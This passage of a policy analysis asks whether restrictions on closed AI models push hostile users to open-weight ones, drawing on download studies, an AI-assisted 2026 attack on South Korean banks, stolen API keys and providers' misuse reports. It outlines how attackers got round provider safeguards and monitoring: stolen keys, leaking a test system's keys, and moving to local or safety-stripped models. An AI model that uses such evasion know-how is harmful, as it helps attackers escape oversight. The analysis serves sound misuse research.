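The two totals for models are close, but partly by coincidence, because the definitions differ. The later study found seven times as many applications. Some of that increase is probably real, given the monthly figures, but the two teams also searched GitHub differently.

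### Why the counts don't reveal intent

The most popular model in the study by Lin and colleagues was Mistral-7B-v0.1, with more than 19 million downloads. Its developer released it without safeguards, as a base model for others to build on, so there were none for anyone to remove. Most of the people who downloaded it may never have wanted a harmful answer.

Download counts are a poor measure of how many people use a model, because a company's servers may download the same model hundreds of times, while a criminal service can download it once and serve thousands of customers.

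The applications are a little more informative because their developers describe what they are for. 10a Labs classified 411 of the 1,643, or 25 percent, as explicitly malicious, meaning they were designed for purposes such as fraud, hacking or writing malware. The other 75 percent were ambiguous. General chatbots made up 37 percent of all the applications, and cybersecurity tools 16 percent. Those security tools might be installed by criminals or by testers whose usual models refuse to discuss exploits.

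Even an application built for crime may have no users. The 1,643 projects had about 11,600 GitHub stars in total, an average of seven each (a star is roughly a bookmark). If, hypothetically, each malicious application had 10 users and each ambiguous one had 500, the malicious ones would make up a quarter of the applications but have only 0.7 percent of the users. If those user numbers were reversed, the malicious applications would have nearly all the users.

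The label also depends on what the researchers regard as crime. Lin and colleagues list erotic roleplay, erotic storytelling, hacking and malicious code as four "cybercriminal activities". Some of the material they found sexualises children, which is a serious crime in many countries. But the category also includes fiction about consenting adults, so it can't be used to count how many criminals use these models.

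Their search of three underground forums gives more direct evidence. It found 32 listings related to uncensored models, and experienced members teaching newcomers to build cheap alternatives to the criminal chatbots sold elsewhere. So some criminals want these models, although saving money was evidently part of the appeal. The 32 listings aren't enough to estimate how many people are involved.

Many safety-stripped models are also too weak to replace a leading closed one. About 41 percent of the entries that 10a Labs found have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good laptop. Such a model can write a threatening email, but it probably can't carry out a long break-in. A hostile user who falls back on one still has a useful tool, but it isn't roughly equivalent to the closed model, so it doesn't count towards r.

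### The attacks on South Korean banks

Investigations of real attacks give much better evidence about intent. In late September and early October 2026, a hacker broke into several South Korean financial companies and stole customer data. CrowdStrike reported in *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) that it had found servers linked to the attacks.

The hacker, probably a Chinese speaker, used ARTEX, an open-source program developed in China that directs a language model through the stages of a penetration test. According to *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (Coker, 2026), ARTEX ran mainly on DeepSeek v4.1-flash. The hacker also used Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and xAI's Grok 4.6 in sessions of Claude Code.

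Users can connect Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to another company's model, as this hacker did, so headlines about "Claude agents" attacking banks are easy to misread. The requests that investigators describe as going to Claude were mostly about what to do with the stolen data. The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026) reports that the hacker asked about marketplaces for Korean data and Telegram groups that sell it. The hacker also asked for a security researcher's résumé, and supplied an age (26) and a university. Bot Mutiny's *Hacker Used ARTEX AI and Claude Agents to Target South Korean Banks* (2026) points out that it is unclear which model answered in the remaining sessions, so even these requests may have gone to a different model.

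Adam Meyers, whose team at CrowdStrike investigated the attacks, considers the hacker relatively unskilled. Moon (2026) asked him in *AI gave the hacker the tools, weak security opened the door* what AI had enabled this person to do, and Meyers answered, "All of it." The AI found and exploited weaknesses in websites, work that used to require a specialist. By 22 October, regulators had confirmed break-ins at 16 financial companies, which exposed the data of about 100,000 people. No one has confirmed how many of those companies this hacker attacked.

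This case weakens the argument that restrictions stop opportunists, because an unskilled person gained enough capability to rob banks by combining models that were easy to get. However, the targets were easy to breach. The hacker got in through neglected supporting systems, such as a loan inquiry service for brokers, and Meyers blames "poor hygiene" for the attacks' success as much as AI for making them possible.

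The case doesn't show that a safety restriction pushed the hacker away from closed models. Nobody has reported that the hacker first tried to break into the banks with Claude or ChatGPT and was refused. Other explanations are at least as plausible, since Anthropic doesn't sell to people in China and DeepSeek's models are cheap. The hacker also still used a closed model, Grok 4.6.

The hacker also didn't need their own hardware to run DeepSeek. CrowdStrike thinks the requests probably went through a reseller, according to the passage that Bot Mutiny quotes. If so, a business could have noticed the attack and either didn't look or didn't care. Proposals that put duties on hosting companies would apply to a case like this if the law could be enforced against the reseller.

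### Attackers who still want closed models

Many criminals go to a lot of trouble to get into closed models, which suggests that open-weight models are less useful for crime. Anthropic describes affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, who took API keys from their victims and used them to run further attacks. They used one stolen key for about three weeks. The hacktivist who attacked European political parties ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys.

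An attacker might prefer a stolen Claude key to an equally good open-weight model just because the key costs nothing to use and the activity appears under its real owner's name. These thefts therefore don't prove that Claude was better for the job.

A Russian-speaking extortionist showed a clearer preference for the best model. This person tricked one AI company's test system into revealing its keys, then used similar techniques on about 30 AI companies in four days. The stated goal was to reach a version of Claude that Anthropic hadn't yet released, but the extortionist tried more than a dozen routes and all of them failed.

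State agencies can afford to run any open-weight model, yet some of them use Claude. Anthropic found a Russian espionage operation that targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Its operators used Claude to rewrite their malware whenever a security product detected it. A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates used Claude to look for unknown flaws in security products, and one of its automated searches found more than a dozen possible flaws in a month.

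OpenAI's investigators have found that hostile users often combine models. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), they describe a probable Russian propaganda operation that asked ChatGPT to write instructions for other companies' video models. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese influence operator who used several models, and explains that attackers may choose a different one for each stage of their work.

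Some of these combinations include a model that no provider can watch.

| Attacker | Closed models | Open-weight or privately run models |
|---|---|---|
| Hacker of South Korean banks | Grok 4.6, possibly Claude | DeepSeek v4.1-flash, GLM-5.3 |
| Consultant working for Mali's intelligence service | Claude, to write the software | Local models in the finished system |
| Chinese defence researcher | Claude, to write the software | A model on an internal network |
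| Kimsuky, a North Korean spy group | ChatGPT in 2025 | Three local set-ups by August 2026 |

The Malian system was designed to monitor about 25 million phone SIM cards. Anthropic's ban on the consultant ended Claude's help with the engineering but did not affect the surveillance, because the finished system ran on the agency's own computers. For the surveillance, r was 100 percent, and no restriction imposed after the system was built could have changed it.

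The North Korean hacking group Kimsuky looks most like a case of displacement from hosted models to local ones. In 2025 the South Korean security company Genians caught the group using ChatGPT to help make a fake military identity card (Fortune, 2025). A year later Genians found that the group had set up three programs for running language models offline, according to The Block's *North Korea's Kimsuky integrates AI into cyberattacks targeting crypto and finance* (2026). The Next Web's *North Korea's hackers are building their own AI tools* presents this as a deliberate way to avoid providers' filters and monitoring.

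That is a reasonable guess about the motive, but confidentiality is another possible one. A spy agency doesn't want to send stolen documents to an American company, however permissive the company's filter is. Hugging Face was similarly glad to keep its logs on its own systems. Kimsuky had also collected Cursor, a commercial coding assistant, so the group may have added local models to its tools without giving up hosted ones.

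### What each investigator can see

Providers' misuse reports may make closed models look more popular with hostile users than they are. Anthropic can investigate people who use Claude, and OpenAI can investigate people who use ChatGPT, but neither can investigate someone who has only ever run open-weight models on their own computer. Suppose 300 attackers use closed models and 700 use only open-weight ones. If providers catch and report a third of the 300, they will publish 100 cases, all involving closed models. They would publish the same 100 cases if no attackers used open-weight models.

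Local models appear in these reports only when an attacker uses them alongside a hosted one, as the consultant in Mali did, so the number of such cases is a minimum. Anthropic also selects the most notable and novel cases and says they aren't typical, so the proportions among them are weak evidence about hostile users in general.

Security companies' evidence about attackers' choice of models has a different bias, because it comes disproportionately from careless attackers, who leave more behind. CrowdStrike learned which models the bank hacker used because the hacker had left session histories in folders that anyone on the internet could open. Careless attackers may be more likely to use whatever is cheap and easy to install.

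Apart from one case of distillation, none of the misuse that Anthropic's report describes between December 2025 and August 2026 involved the company's strongest models, the Fable and Mythos classes. The attackers used weaker models from the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus lines. This may mean that the filters on Fable and the vetting for Mythos worked. But Fable had been public for less than three months, including the 19 days when nobody could use it, and undetected misuse would not appear in the report.

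### How the capability gap changes retained access

A restriction on closed models can deny hostile users a new ability only until an open-weight model gains the same ability. The AI Security Institute estimates that this takes four to seven months in cybersecurity, down from six to ten months in 2025.

The effect on r is easy to estimate under simple assumptions. Let v be the share of hostile users who evade the restriction on the closed model, and g the lag in months. Until month g, only the evaders have the new ability, so r equals v. After that, everyone can get it from an open-weight model, and r is 100 percent. The average over the first year is

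(g × v + (12 − g)) / 12.

If 30 percent evade the restriction, a lag of seven months gives an average r of 59 percent, and a lag of four months gives 77 percent. With the longer lags of 2025, the average would have been between 42 and 65 percent. The lag shortened by only two or three months, but that removed a good part of the benefit.

These figures are probably too high, because not every hostile user can run a large open-weight model as soon as it appears, and some of these models refuse the crudest requests. People limited to a laptop are more than seven months behind. But resellers and hosting companies mostly solve the hardware problem, as they seem to have done for the bank hacker.

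The lag also matters only for tasks that need a recent ability. The attacks in South Korea relied partly on SQL injection, which exploits the way a website passes text to its database. Criminals have used it for decades, and older models handle it well. For such an attack, r is already close to 100 percent, and delaying open-weight models by another six months would make little difference. Finding unknown flaws in a well-built security product is much harder, so a lag of a few months may determine whether an attacker finds any. A single value of r for "cyber misuse" would hide this difference.

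### Data that would measure displacement

To find out whether a restriction sends people to open-weight models, researchers need to know what the same people used before and after it. Several restrictions have exact dates. Anthropic excluded the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies on 5 September 2025, within the period OpenRouter's data covers. OpenRouter could check, for example, whether customers billed in Singapore who had relied on Claude moved to open-weight models in the following weeks more often than those who had relied on other closed models.

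A comparison group is essential because new models appear all the time and can change the open-weight share even if the filter has no effect. Suppose a provider tightens its cyber filter and the open-weight share of security requests then rises from 30 to 42 percent. If the share for translation, which the filter doesn't affect, rises from 30 to 35 percent over the same weeks, about 5 of the 12 points probably reflect better or cheaper models. The other 7 are a fair estimate of the filter's effect. Brown and colleagues used the same logic in their study of age checks.

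Anthropic loosened a filter in Fable 5.1, which also offers a way to test whether refusals had been driving security teams to open-weight models. If they had, some of that traffic should have come back soon after the release. If none did, the teams had either left for other reasons or grown used to the open-weight models.

Traffic figures can't separate careful users from hostile ones, since both send requests about security. The best way to study hostile users would be to start with the accounts that providers have already banned. A provider and a company that hosts open-weight models could compare coded versions of their customers' payment details without revealing names. Suppose that 150 of 1,000 banned users appear among the host's customers within a month, compared with 30 of 1,000 similar customers who weren't banned. At least 12 percent of the banned users would then have moved because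 of the ban. The true figure could be much higher, because some would use new identities or run a model privately. The comparison would also put careful users at risk, since a person banned by mistake could end up on a list that other companies consult.

Only the people who investigate break-ins can learn much about models on private machines. CrowdStrike's work in South Korea shows that an attacker's files sometimes record which model the attacker used, how they reached it and what they asked it to do. If security companies noted these details in every case and published the totals each quarter, researchers could check whether attacks with local models became more common after a restriction. The totals would omit attackers who erase their files, but changes between quarters would still be informative if attackers were about as likely to erase them after the restriction as before it.
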